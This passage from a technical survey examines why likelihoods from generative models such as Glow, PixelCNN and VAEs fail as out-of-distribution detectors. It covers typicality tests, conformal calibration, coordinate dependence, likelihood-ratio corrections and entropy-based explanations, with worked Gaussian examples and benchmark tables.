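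A log-concave density in 3,072 dimensions therefore has scores with a standard deviation of at most 55.4 nats. Fradelizi and colleagues also show that, with r(u) = u − ln(1 + u), the score exceeds its average by nt or more with probability at most e^(−n·r(−t)), and falls short by more than nt with probability at most e^(−n·r(t)). The probability of a score at least 291.8 nats above average is then at most about 4 in 10 million. The bounds also give a threshold without any calibration data. If P is log-concave and the model is exact, flagging scores more than 153 nats from the average causes at most 5% false alarms and still catches practically every draw from the shrunken Gaussian. *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (2020) mentions a later variance bound by Li and colleagues for convex measures, a wider class than log-concave densities.

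### Why photographs fall outside the theorem

The distribution of photographs is probably not log-concave. If it were, the pixel-by-pixel average of a frog photograph and a ship photograph would have a density at least as high as the geometric mean of the two originals' densities. Real collections contain many frogs and ships but hardly any such blends. A log-concave density also cannot have separate peaks, though one would expect them in a collection with ten kinds of object.

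Fradelizi and colleagues show that the log-density of a log-concave distribution never exceeds its mean by more than one nat per coordinate. In the 2018 experiment, the constant grey image scored 1.99 nats per coordinate higher than the CIFAR-10 test images, and the black image scored 1.82 higher than the Fashion-MNIST test images. Both gaps exceed the bound, so either the data are not log-concave or the model is badly wrong about those images, or both.

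Without log-concavity, the scores need not cluster around their average. Suppose genuine data come half from the standard Gaussian and half from the shrunken one, and the model is perfect. The scores then form two clusters, near −4,360 and −4,036 nats, each with a standard deviation of about 39. The average, −4,198, lies between them, where genuine data almost never score. Inputs from a foreign source that score −4,198 would therefore pass a test that measures distance from the average. A better test for such data would estimate how common each score is among training inputs and flag inputs with rare scores. Lily Zhang and colleagues recommend this as a simplified form of a method by Morningstar and colleagues.

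### The typicality test

The test of Nalisnick and colleagues requires only a model that can compute or approximate log p_θ(x).

1. Choose a batch size M, the number of inputs to judge together.
2. Estimate the entropy by the average of −log p_θ over the training set.
3. Draw K = 50 batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out genuine data. For each batch, compute the distance between its average −log p_θ and the entropy estimate.
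4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these 50 distances.
5. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

Step 2 departs from the theory because it replaces the model's entropy, which is an average over the model's own samples, with a training-set average that also includes the error of fit, KL(P||P_θ). Nalisnick and colleagues tried both and found that the training set usually worked better. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the version based on samples flagged no batches of NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, at M = 10 or M = 25. The training-set version flagged 69% at M = 10 and 100% at M = 25. In practice, then, the test mainly checks whether a batch's average log-likelihood is close to that of the training data, rather than whether the batch is in the model's typical set.

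Centring the test on the training set weakens it when the model overfits. The 2018 Glow model scored CIFAR-10 training images 0.078 bits per dimension better than test images, or 166 nats per image. Even very large genuine batches then lie 166 nats from the centre, so the threshold cannot be lower than that without rejecting them. A source that scores up to 332 nats above held-out data would therefore pass at any batch size. Centring the test on held-out data would avoid this.

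Larger batches help because the standard deviation of an average of M scores is √M times smaller than that of a single score. Suppose a source shrinks every draw from the standard Gaussian by 1%, which raises the average score by 31 nats. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects 12% of single draws from this source, but 98% of batches of 25. The gain depends on the whole batch coming from one source. Lily Zhang and colleagues stress that only M = 1 is relevant for a classifier that must accept or reject each image as it arrives.

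The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Model and training set | Foreign set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
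| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

With ten images, the test detects the reversed pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN every time, whereas the one-sided rule did worse than chance. A two-sample t-test on the likelihoods did about as well as this test (44% at M = 2 for the same pair), so most of the improvement comes from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and little comes from the bootstrap.

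If the gap between the two datasets was again about 2,290 nats and the scores were roughly Gaussian, the 42% at M = 2 implies that the scores of single CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of around 1,300 nats. They would then be much less concentrated than under a log-concave density, where the standard deviation could be at most 55.4 nats. Both the shift and the spread are thus much larger in real images than in the Gaussian example.

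The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 5%, against an intended 1%. Part of the excess is expected, because the 99th percentile of only 50 distances lies close to the largest one, and the distance for a new genuine batch would exceed the largest of 50 independent distances about once in 51 trials.

### Exact control of false alarms

The same counting argument gives a guarantee for any sample size and any score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it for outlier detection. Set aside n genuine inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute their scores s_1, …, s_n, with low scores counting as suspicious. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

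p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. In a typicality test, s(x) can be minus the distance between log p_θ(x) and its average over the training data.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the inputs does not change their joint distribution. If x comes from P, independently of the calibration inputs, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable. The rank of s(x) among them is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1, provided there are no ties. Since p(x) is this rank divided by n + 1, it is at most α with probability at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes the detector less likely to flag x.

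Suppose 11 of 999 calibration images score at least as far from the training average as a new image does. The new image's p-value is 12/1,000 = 0.012, so the detector flags it at α = 5% but not at 1%. A draw from the shrunken Gaussian that scores 292 nats above the average would almost certainly be farther from that average than every calibration input, so its p-value would be 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 inputs.

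The proof holds for any score, so the guarantee does not ensure that the test has power to detect out-of-distribution data. For example, if the score is log p, the p-values for the source of absolute values have the same distribution as those for genuine data. The guarantee also fails if the distribution of genuine data changes after calibration, because the new scores are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores.

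#### One calibration set

The limit α is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. A user usually has only one calibration set, and the false-alarm rate with that set may exceed α. With continuous scores, the rate for a given set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. At α = 5% and n = 999, about one user in ten has a rate above 5.9%. At n = 99, one in ten has a rate above roughly 8%.

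Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values with calibration-conditional validity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the false-alarm rate of these p-values is at most t for every threshold t at once. The true false-alarm rates at the n calibration scores behave like n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted by size. The construction finds limits b_1 ≤ … ≤ b_n such that, with probability 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most b_i for every i. It then replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with b_i. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The stronger guarantee always reduces power somewhat, but the standard concentration inequality for this problem would add about 0.039 to every p-value, a large increase for the small ones that lead to detections.

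#### Many inputs at once

Conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent, because an unusual set shifts all of them together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this the main challenge in testing many inputs. With n calibration inputs, the correlation between the p-values of two genuine inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates over many inputs. Fisher's method, which tests a group of inputs by summing the logarithms of their p-values, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues prove that with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its false-alarm rate approaches 20.5% as both sets grow, instead of the nominal 5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate exceeds about 72%. They also derive a threshold that corrects for the dependence.

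The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of genuine inputs among those flagged is at most α, again on average over calibration sets. Detection can require a large calibration set. If one input among 1,000 is foreign and no other p-value is small, the procedure flags it at α = 10% only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

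### Foreign data with typical likelihoods

Conformal calibration cannot help when foreign inputs have the same scores as genuine ones, which happens with ordinary datasets. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of batches, even at M = 150. One explanation is that the average scores of the two datasets nearly coincide. As M grows, the test statistic converges to the distance between the foreign average and the training average, so the test misses a source whose average matches the training average, however large the batch. This is simpler than the explanation given by Nalisnick and colleagues, who find the result unsurprising because, they say, CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. By their own analysis, the test should fail when the foreign typical set lies inside the model's, which is the opposite inclusion.

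The test does worse with Glow trained on CelebA faces. The scores of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peak at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR images as a whole score closer to the training average than the held-out faces do. No threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces. The scores overlap less under a PixelCNN or a VAE, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. With the PixelCNN, however, the test flags only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size in the table. A kernel test that compared the inputs through the gradients of the model's log-likelihood flagged all of these batches at M = 10, so the model contains information that its likelihood values lack.

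Simple image editing can produce the same overlap on purpose. Yufeng Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, doubled the contrast of SVHN images. Under Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of the edited images coincided with those of CIFAR-10, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided test could separate the two datasets. The edit requires no knowledge of the model's parameters, and similar edits worked for almost all the dataset pairs they tried. The second-order formula of Nalisnick and colleagues correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it puts the necessary contrast factor at only about 1.1.

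In the Gaussian example, taking the absolute value of each coordinate and multiplying by 0.9 gives a source that the two-sided test detects easily. Dividing its draws by 0.9 gives their scores exactly the same distribution as those of genuine draws, so the test can no longer distinguish the two, even though every coordinate is still non-negative.

Yufeng Zhang and colleagues also manipulated the latent codes z = f(x) of a flow. Their Glow model for Fashion-MNIST used a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, whose annulus has radius √768, or about 27.7. They encoded foreign images, rescaled each code to that length, and decoded it. The results looked much like the originals. Foreign images can therefore have codes on the annulus, where a test that checks only the code's length will miss them. A test on the full log-likelihood also uses the flow's volume term, so it might still catch these images,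 but the contrast edit defeats that test too.

### The arbitrariness objection

The usual justification for treating inputs outside the typical set as foreign is that the set is small and has probability close to 1 under P. Lily Zhang and colleagues object that other sets have both properties, so nothing about P makes the typical set special. Their example is a long sequence of independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of a one. Typical sequences contain about 75% ones, so the all-ones sequence is not typical, even though it is the most probable. With 3,072 flips, it is 3^768 times as probable as a sequence with exactly 75% ones. Replacing one such sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, but the new set excludes a sequence that looks normal.

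The objection is stronger for the Gaussian, where the smallest region with 95% probability is a ball around the origin, which includes the points of highest density. A shell that leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side also has 95% probability, but its volume is more than 100,000 times that of the ball. Choosing the smaller region would therefore favour Bishop's one-sided rule. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the typical set is not the smallest set of high probability, but reply that its size is of the same order. This is true on the scale information theorists use, since the log-volumes here differ by only about 0.004 nats per coordinate, but it gives no reason to prefer the shell.

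A better defense of the typicality test is that a detector using only the likelihood cannot exchange one typical sequence for the all-ones sequence, because it gives the same score to all sequences with the same number of ones. It can only choose which scores to accept. Rejecting very high scores adds almost no false alarms, since genuine data rarely produce them, and it catches any source that does. The one-sided rule accepts those scores, which barely reduces false alarms. This defense assumes that foreign sources with unusually high scores are worth catching, which cannot follow from P alone. The 2018 experiments support this assumption for images, because house numbers, handwritten digits and constant images all scored high.

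Lily Zhang and colleagues give a reason to use the test that does not involve typical sets. They attribute the high scores of house-number images to errors in the model. If the model wrongly assigns these images high density, their scores will still be farther from the training average than those of held-out genuine images, so a test of that distance will detect them.

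## Comparing two densities instead of reading one

Bishop's rule and the typicality test both classify an input by its log-likelihood alone. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that log-likelihood cannot guarantee detection even if the model matches the true distribution exactly, because it depends on the coordinates used to record the data. They find it more promising to compare two densities, one for genuine data and one for foreign data. This comparison does not depend on the coordinates, but it requires a guess about where foreign data come from.

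### Densities after a change of coordinates

If a photograph of a dog is converted to another file format without losing information, a perfect classifier should give both files the same label. Le Lan and Dinh extend this principle from classification to anomaly detection. Given unlimited data and model capacity, a detector should give the same result under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates f.

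Density-based detectors violate this principle. By the change-of-variables formula, the density at f(x) in the new coordinates is p(x) divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so Bishop's rule flags 0.2 first. Suppose an instrument records z = x⁴ instead. Dividing 2x by the derivative 4x³ gives z a density of 1/(2x²), which is 12.5 at x = 0.2 and 0.78 at x = 0.8, so the rule now flags 0.8 first. If the instrument records x², the density is 1 everywhere and the rule cannot rank the inputs. The typicality test also fails in this case, because every input's score equals the average.

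Ordinary image processing makes changes of this kind. Image files usually store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light intensity. If one image has half the light of another in every pixel, converting the stored values back to light intensity raises the darker image's log-density, relative to the brighter one's, by 3,072 × (1 − 1/2.2) × ln 2, or about 1,160 nats. This is half the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the 2018 experiment.

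Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Suppose P has positive density p on a convex region, and s is any continuous function that stays above some positive number. Then some invertible map gives each input x the density s(x). The map changes only one coordinate, replacing it with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. This divides the density p by the integral's derivative, p/s, which leaves s. (The map x⁴ is the one-dimensional case with s(x) = 1/(2x²).) An adversary could pick a ball of normal inputs that holds less than half the probability, and set the density to 0.1 inside it and 1 elsewhere. Both Bishop's rule and the typicality test would then flag the ball and accept everything else.

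The problem remains even if the new coordinates must follow a familiar distribution. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can exchange the densities of any two inputs without changing the overall distribution. They map the distribution to a uniform one on a cube, swap the two points with a rotation that decreases to zero a short distance away, and map back. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian example, such a map could send an input at distance 55.4 to the origin, where the density is highest, while the data as a whole would still follow a standard Gaussian. So even a normalizing flow that maps its training data perfectly onto a Gaussian can send any particular input to a point of high or low density.

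Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel coordinates. They drew 15,625 pixels, nearly all black, with a few white ones and fewer still of one dark shade of grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times as large as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001 and is the only colour that a density-based detector flags. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the two densities are equal only if it is 1/1001.)

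The constructions do not carry over directly to models such as PixelCNN, which assign probabilities to discrete images, because relabelling the images leaves their probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh reply that someone still had to choose the discrete units, for example how to cut a text into tokens, and that this choice affects the probabilities. A more serious limit is that the theorems prove only that misleading coordinates exist, not that pixel values are misleading for photographs. They still imply that anyone who thresholds a density needs a reason to trust the coordinates.

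### The likelihood ratio and the Neyman–Pearson lemma

If foreign inputs have density q, a change of coordinates divides p(x) and q(x) by the same factor, so the ratio p(x)/q(x) does not change. The table continues the one-dimensional example with foreign inputs uniform in x. Its last column gives the AUROC of Bishop's rule, which uses only p.

| Recorded value | p at x = 0.2 and 0.8 | q at x = 0.2 and 0.8 | p/q at x = 0.2 and 0.8 | AUROC using p alone |
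|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.67 |
| x² | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 0.625 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.50 |
| x⁴ | 12.5 and 0.78 | 31.25 and 0.49 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.33 |

A detector that flags low values of p/q has an AUROC of 0.67 in all three rows. No other detector can do better against this source, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. If the test that flags x whenever q(x)/p(x) > c has false-alarm rate α, then no test with a false-alarm rate of at most α has higher power. (If many inputs have a ratio of exactly c, the test may have to flag some of them at random to reach α.)

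To prove this, let T(x) be 1 if the ratio test flags x and 0 otherwise, and define T′(x) the same way for any competing test. T is 1 where q exceeds cp, so it is at least T′ there, and it is 0 everywhere else, so it is at most T′. The product (T − T′)(q − cp) is therefore never negative. Integrating it over all inputs shows that the power of T exceeds that of T′ by at least c times the difference between their false-alarm rates. That difference is not negative because T′ has a rate of at most α.

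In the Gaussian example, the log-ratio for the shrunken source is log q(x)/p(x) = 323.7 − 0.117 ||x||². It is largest near the origin, so the best possible test against this source flags inputs with high likelihoods, the opposite of Bishop's rule. For the source that takes absolute values, the ratio is 2^3,072 when no coordinate is negative and zero otherwise. The ratio test detects every foreign input from this source with practically no false alarms, while a test using the likelihood alone detects only 5% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

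These results require the correct Q. Suppose an engineer builds the test for the shrunken Gaussian, but the foreign inputs come from a Gaussian stretched to a variance of 1.218. These inputs lie farther from the origin than almost all genuine inputs, so a test that flags short distances detects almost none of them. Against the source of absolute values, the test's power only equals its false-alarm rate. The lemma guarantees optimality only against the Q used to build the test, and no test works against every Q.

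### Stand-ins for the foreign source

Users rarely know Q, so practical methods replace q(x) with another function b(x) and flag inputs where log p_θ(x) − log b(x) is low.

#### A background model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria missing from the training data. They trained an autoregressive model on fragments of 250 bases from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes that biologists discovered after 2016. Using the likelihood to detect the new classes gave an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a fragment, a general statistic that is of little use for telling whether the bacterium is new. In Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood similarly had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels.

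Ren and colleagues assume that each input consists of a background part and a semantic part, generated independently, so that the log-likelihood is the sum of two terms. To isolate the semantic term, they train a second model on damaged copies of the training data, in which each position has a chance, usually between 10% and 20%, of changing to another random value. The damage destroys the meaningful patterns but is meant to preserve the background statistics. If the two models describe the background equally well, the background term cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods.

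The ratio raised the AUROC for bacteria to 0.755. With PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The method did use some OOD examples, because Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other OOD datasets, such as NotMNIST for the Fashion-MNIST model.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not explain these gains, because it makes the ratio optimal for detecting damaged pictures of clothing, not handwritten digits. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate genuine images from damaged ones. With unlimited data, such a classifier would rank images in the same order as the ratio of the two true densities, but theirs scored 0.455 on MNIST, below chance. The ratio's success therefore seems to come from how the two learned models extrapolate to digits.

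#### A compressor

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use the size of a losslessly compressed image in place of a second model. They noticed that generative models give high likelihoods to simple images. When they smoothed random noise in steps until each image had a single colour, the likelihood under Glow rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, the compressed size correlated with the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 at −0.90 or stronger. A detector that used only the compressed size had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

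Their input-complexity score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p_θ(x) − L(x).

A high S suggests that an image is out-of-distribution. A code that spends ℓ bits on an image corresponds to a distribution that gives the image probability 2^−ℓ, so S is a log-ratio in which the compressor serves as Q. L can also be read as a correction for entropy. With the FLIF image compressor and Glow, the AUROC rose to 0.950 on SVHN, and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. The method requires no extra training, and the only setting to choose is the compressor. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, extended the idea to diffusion models with a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio.

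The detector's performance can depend heavily on which compressor stands in for Q. For Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with lossless FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, the latter two also lossless. Changing only the compressor took the detector from nearly perfect to no better than chance. The best compressor also varies with the datasets, and JPEG2000 did best of the three on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.974.

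#### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit found in *Likelihood Regret* (2020) that both of these scores can fail with variational autoencoders (VAEs). For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the background model gave an AUROC of only 0.265 on SVHN. Input complexity reached about 0.91 on SVHN but only 0.03 to 0.05 on random noise, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly. Input complexity fails on noise because the VAE's log-likelihood for noise is only 1.9 bits per dimension lower than for CIFAR-10, which is less than the difference in compressed size. Under Glow, the gap is 5.3 bits per dimension.

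Their alternative score, called regret, is how far the VAE's lower bound on an input's log-likelihood can be raised by tuning the model to that input. For each test input, the method keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the encoder, or just the mean and variance of the latent code. Regret should be small for in-distribution inputs, because training has already tuned the encoder for them. It had an AUROC of 0.875 on SVHN and 0.994 on noise, but only 0.714 on CelebA's faces and 0.691 on LSUN, a collection of scenes. When the decoder was adjusted too, the model fitted any single image well, and the AUROC on SVHN dropped to 0.195.

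Xiao and colleagues describe regret as a log likelihood ratio, but the lemma's guarantee does not cover it, because no foreign distribution Q enters the calculation. The likelihood of an input under a VAE depends on the decoder and the distribution of codes. Computing regret keeps both fixed and adjusts only the encoder, which tightens the lower bound on that likelihood. Regret is therefore the difference between two bounds on the same likelihood, and it measures how poor the encoder's original code was.

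#### A stand-in that does not fit

In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested how sensitive the background-model ratio is to the choice of background. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and used CelebA faces as foreign data, changing only the brightness of the faces. As brightness increased from a fifth of normal to 1.8 times normal, the AUROC rose from 0.010 to 0.870 when the background model was trained on images corrupted with random noise, but fell from 0.941 to 0.004 when the images were corrupted with Gaussian blurring. At normal brightness, both versions were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.333 for noise and 0.458 for blurring.

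Choi and colleagues conclude that detectors should not rely on artificial outliers at all. Their score measures how strongly a test input would pull the model's parameters away from their trained values, and it ranged from 0.774 to 0.976 in the same experiment. They also object that likelihood regret depends on the VAE's narrow latent code and requires a separate optimisation for every input.

### When foreign data are uniform

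Bishop's rule is a ratio test of the same kind, with a constant in place of q(x), so it is optimal when foreign data are uniform over the region that genuine data occupy. The AUROC result that Järve and colleagues prove follows from the lemma. If a test has the highest power at every false-alarm rate, its curve of power against false-alarm rate lies on or above every other curve and has the largest area under it.

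Järve and colleagues also ask when a detector that uses only p(x) can be optimal. The ratio q/p must then be a function of p, so q must be equal wherever p is equal. For Bishop's rule to be optimal, the ratio must also fall as p rises. Uniform foreign data meet both conditions. So does the stretched Gaussian in the Gaussian example, because its ratio rises with distance from the origin while p falls. The shrunken Gaussian meets only the first condition. Its ratio rises with p, so Bishop's rule ranks the inputs in the worst possible order.

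Whether foreign data are uniform depends on the coordinates. In the one-dimensional example they are uniform in x, and Bishop's rule reaches the optimal AUROC of 0.67, but changing the coordinate to x⁴ makes them non-uniform and lowers the rule's AUROC to 0.33. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation always makes foreign data uniform, but they leave the proof to future work. The map to a cube that Le Lan and Dinh use does this when Q has positive density on a convex region. In the new coordinates, however, the density of genuine data is p(x)/q(x), so finding these coordinates requires knowing as much about Q as computing the ratio directly.

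### Likelihoods of learned features

Järve and colleagues suspected that likelihood fails because it is computed in pixel coordinates, and that it would work better on the features a classifier computes from an image. They ran each training image through ResNet-18, a standard image classifier already trained with class labels, and recorded the 512 numbers produced by its last hidden layer. They then trained a diffusion model on these vectors. For each test image, they computed the log-likelihood of its features by following the probability-flow equation from the features to a point whose density under a Gaussian is known.

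They also tried two other scores. One is the Gaussian density of the endpoint, without the change of volume along the path. The other, which they call top-K diffusion loss, measures how accurately the diffusion model predicts added noise, rather than a likelihood. The model makes a prediction conditioned on each of the classifier's five most probable classes, and the input is treated as normal if one class clearly gives the best prediction.

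The experiment used OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides foreign datasets into those that resemble the training data (near) and those that don't (far). For a model trained on CIFAR-10, for example, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far. Järve and colleagues compared their scores with six leading methods that use the same trained classifier. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group, with the best of the six methods chosen separately for each column.

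| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six existing methods | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.939 |
| Log-likelihood of features | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Gaussian density of endpoint | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Top-K diffusion loss | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
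| Single Gaussian fitted to features | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |

The results on CIFAR-10 support the idea that the choice of space matters. The log-likelihood of the features had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN, where Serrà and colleagues measured 0.083 for Glow's likelihood of the pixels. The average scores are close to those of the best existing methods but never exceed them. The classifier may explain part of the improvement over the pixel models, since it had already learned features that separate kinds of objects from labeled data, while the pixel models were trained without labels.

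On ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the log-likelihood was barely better than chance on near datasets. A single Gaussian with independent coordinates, which takes less than a minute to fit, did considerably better. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes, but they did not test a larger one.

They also conclude that better density estimators detect foreign data better, except on ImageNet-200. Their other results do not fully support this. A mixture of Gaussians should fit the features at least as well as a single Gaussian, which is a special case of it, but the mixture had a lower AUROC in five of the six columns. A closer fit to genuine data need not improve the ranking of foreign inputs, because the ranking also depends on where those inputs lie.

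The experiment does not test whether foreign features are uniform, the assumption under which the theorem guarantees an optimal AUROC. Good results on CIFAR-10 are no evidence for this assumption, since Bishop's rule can also work well against sources that are far from uniform. The 512 features are also only one of many possible choices of coordinates. Applying a nonlinear invertible function to each feature would preserve all the information but could change how the images rank by density, and therefore the AUROC of the log-likelihood.

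## Correcting likelihood for entropy and dimension

House numbers and handwritten digits look simpler than the photographs and pictures of clothing they were compared with in 2018. Some researchers attribute the likelihood reversal to this simplicity rather than to a fault in the model. To measure simplicity, some use entropy and others dimension, and each measure suggests a way to correct the likelihood.

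### The entropy condition

By the identity for the gap between average scores, foreign inputs score higher on average than genuine ones exactly when

KL(Q||P_θ) + H(Q) < KL(P||P_θ) + H(P).

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that this can happen even when the model fits P much better than Q, if H(Q) is low enough. The entropy difference would also explain why the reversal occurs in only one direction, since exchanging the two datasets changes its sign.

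They did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in high dimension. The average negative log-likelihood under any model is an upper limit on the entropy, so the 2018 scores limit the entropy to 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN and 3.464 for CIFAR-10. The scores give no lower limit. If Glow fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the entropy of CIFAR-10 would equal 3.464 and the entropy difference would account for the whole reversal. If the true entropy is much lower, Glow's fitting errors account for some or all of the reversal.

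*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) provides more direct evidence by changing the images. Osada and colleagues simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels and made others more complex by adding noise, measuring complexity by compressed size. In all five flow architectures they tested, simpler images received latent codes of higher density. In the three architectures whose volume term varies between images, simpler images also had a higher volume term. They suggest this explains why a typicality test on the codes misses SVHN. The codes of its house-number images would otherwise lie outside the Gaussian annulus, but the images' simplicity moves the codes inwards, and they happen to fall on it.

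Compressed size describes a single image, whereas entropy describes a whole source, so entropy can be low even when compressed size is large. The jammed camera always produces the same image, so it has far less entropy than genuine data, but its average score is the same. Low entropy makes high scores possible but does not guarantee them, because a source that repeats one complex image has low entropy and still scores low.

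The entropy argument also assumes that P and Q have the same support. If their supports did not overlap, a perfect model would give out-of-distribution inputs an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, since nobody observes this in practice.

### What a ratio cancels

Their account of why ratio scores help uses the same identity. Let R be the reference distribution, with density r, that the score divides by. When the identity is applied to p_θ and to r, the entropy of each source appears twice with opposite signs, which leaves

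E_P[log p_θ/r] − E_Q[log p_θ/r] = KL(Q||P_θ) − KL(P||P_θ) + KL(P||R) − KL(Q||R).

For a good model, the first two terms help detection. The last two do not hinder it if the reference is at least as close to the foreign data as to the genuine data, a condition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state.

The condition matters because a broad reference can be far from a simple source. In the Gaussian example, a reference with variance 4 in every coordinate is 977 nats from P but 1,228 nats from the shrunken Gaussian. The entropy terms cancel, but draws from the shrunken Gaussian still score 219 nats higher on average than draws from P. The ratio to any centred Gaussian wider than P ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does.

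Cancelling entropy also worsens detection when foreign images are more complex than the training images, because the entropy difference then helps tell them apart. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained a flow on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as foreign data. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.987, but the compression correction lowered it to 0.771 and the ratio to a background model lowered it to 0.302. The size of the drop depends on the model. In experiments by Kim and Yoon, the background ratio had an AUROC of only 0.108 on this pair with Glow, but 0.964 with ResFlow, another type of flow.

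### High density with negligible probability

Kamkari and colleagues also ask why models never generate the out-of-distribution images to which they assign high densities. They answer that these images can lie in regions too thin to hold much probability.

They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The genuine component has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The foreign component has standard deviation σ in only one direction and ε in the other two, and the model gives it a tiny weight δ. The density is higher at the foreign centre than at the genuine centre when ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, the foreign centre has ten times the density, although only one sample in a million comes from that component.

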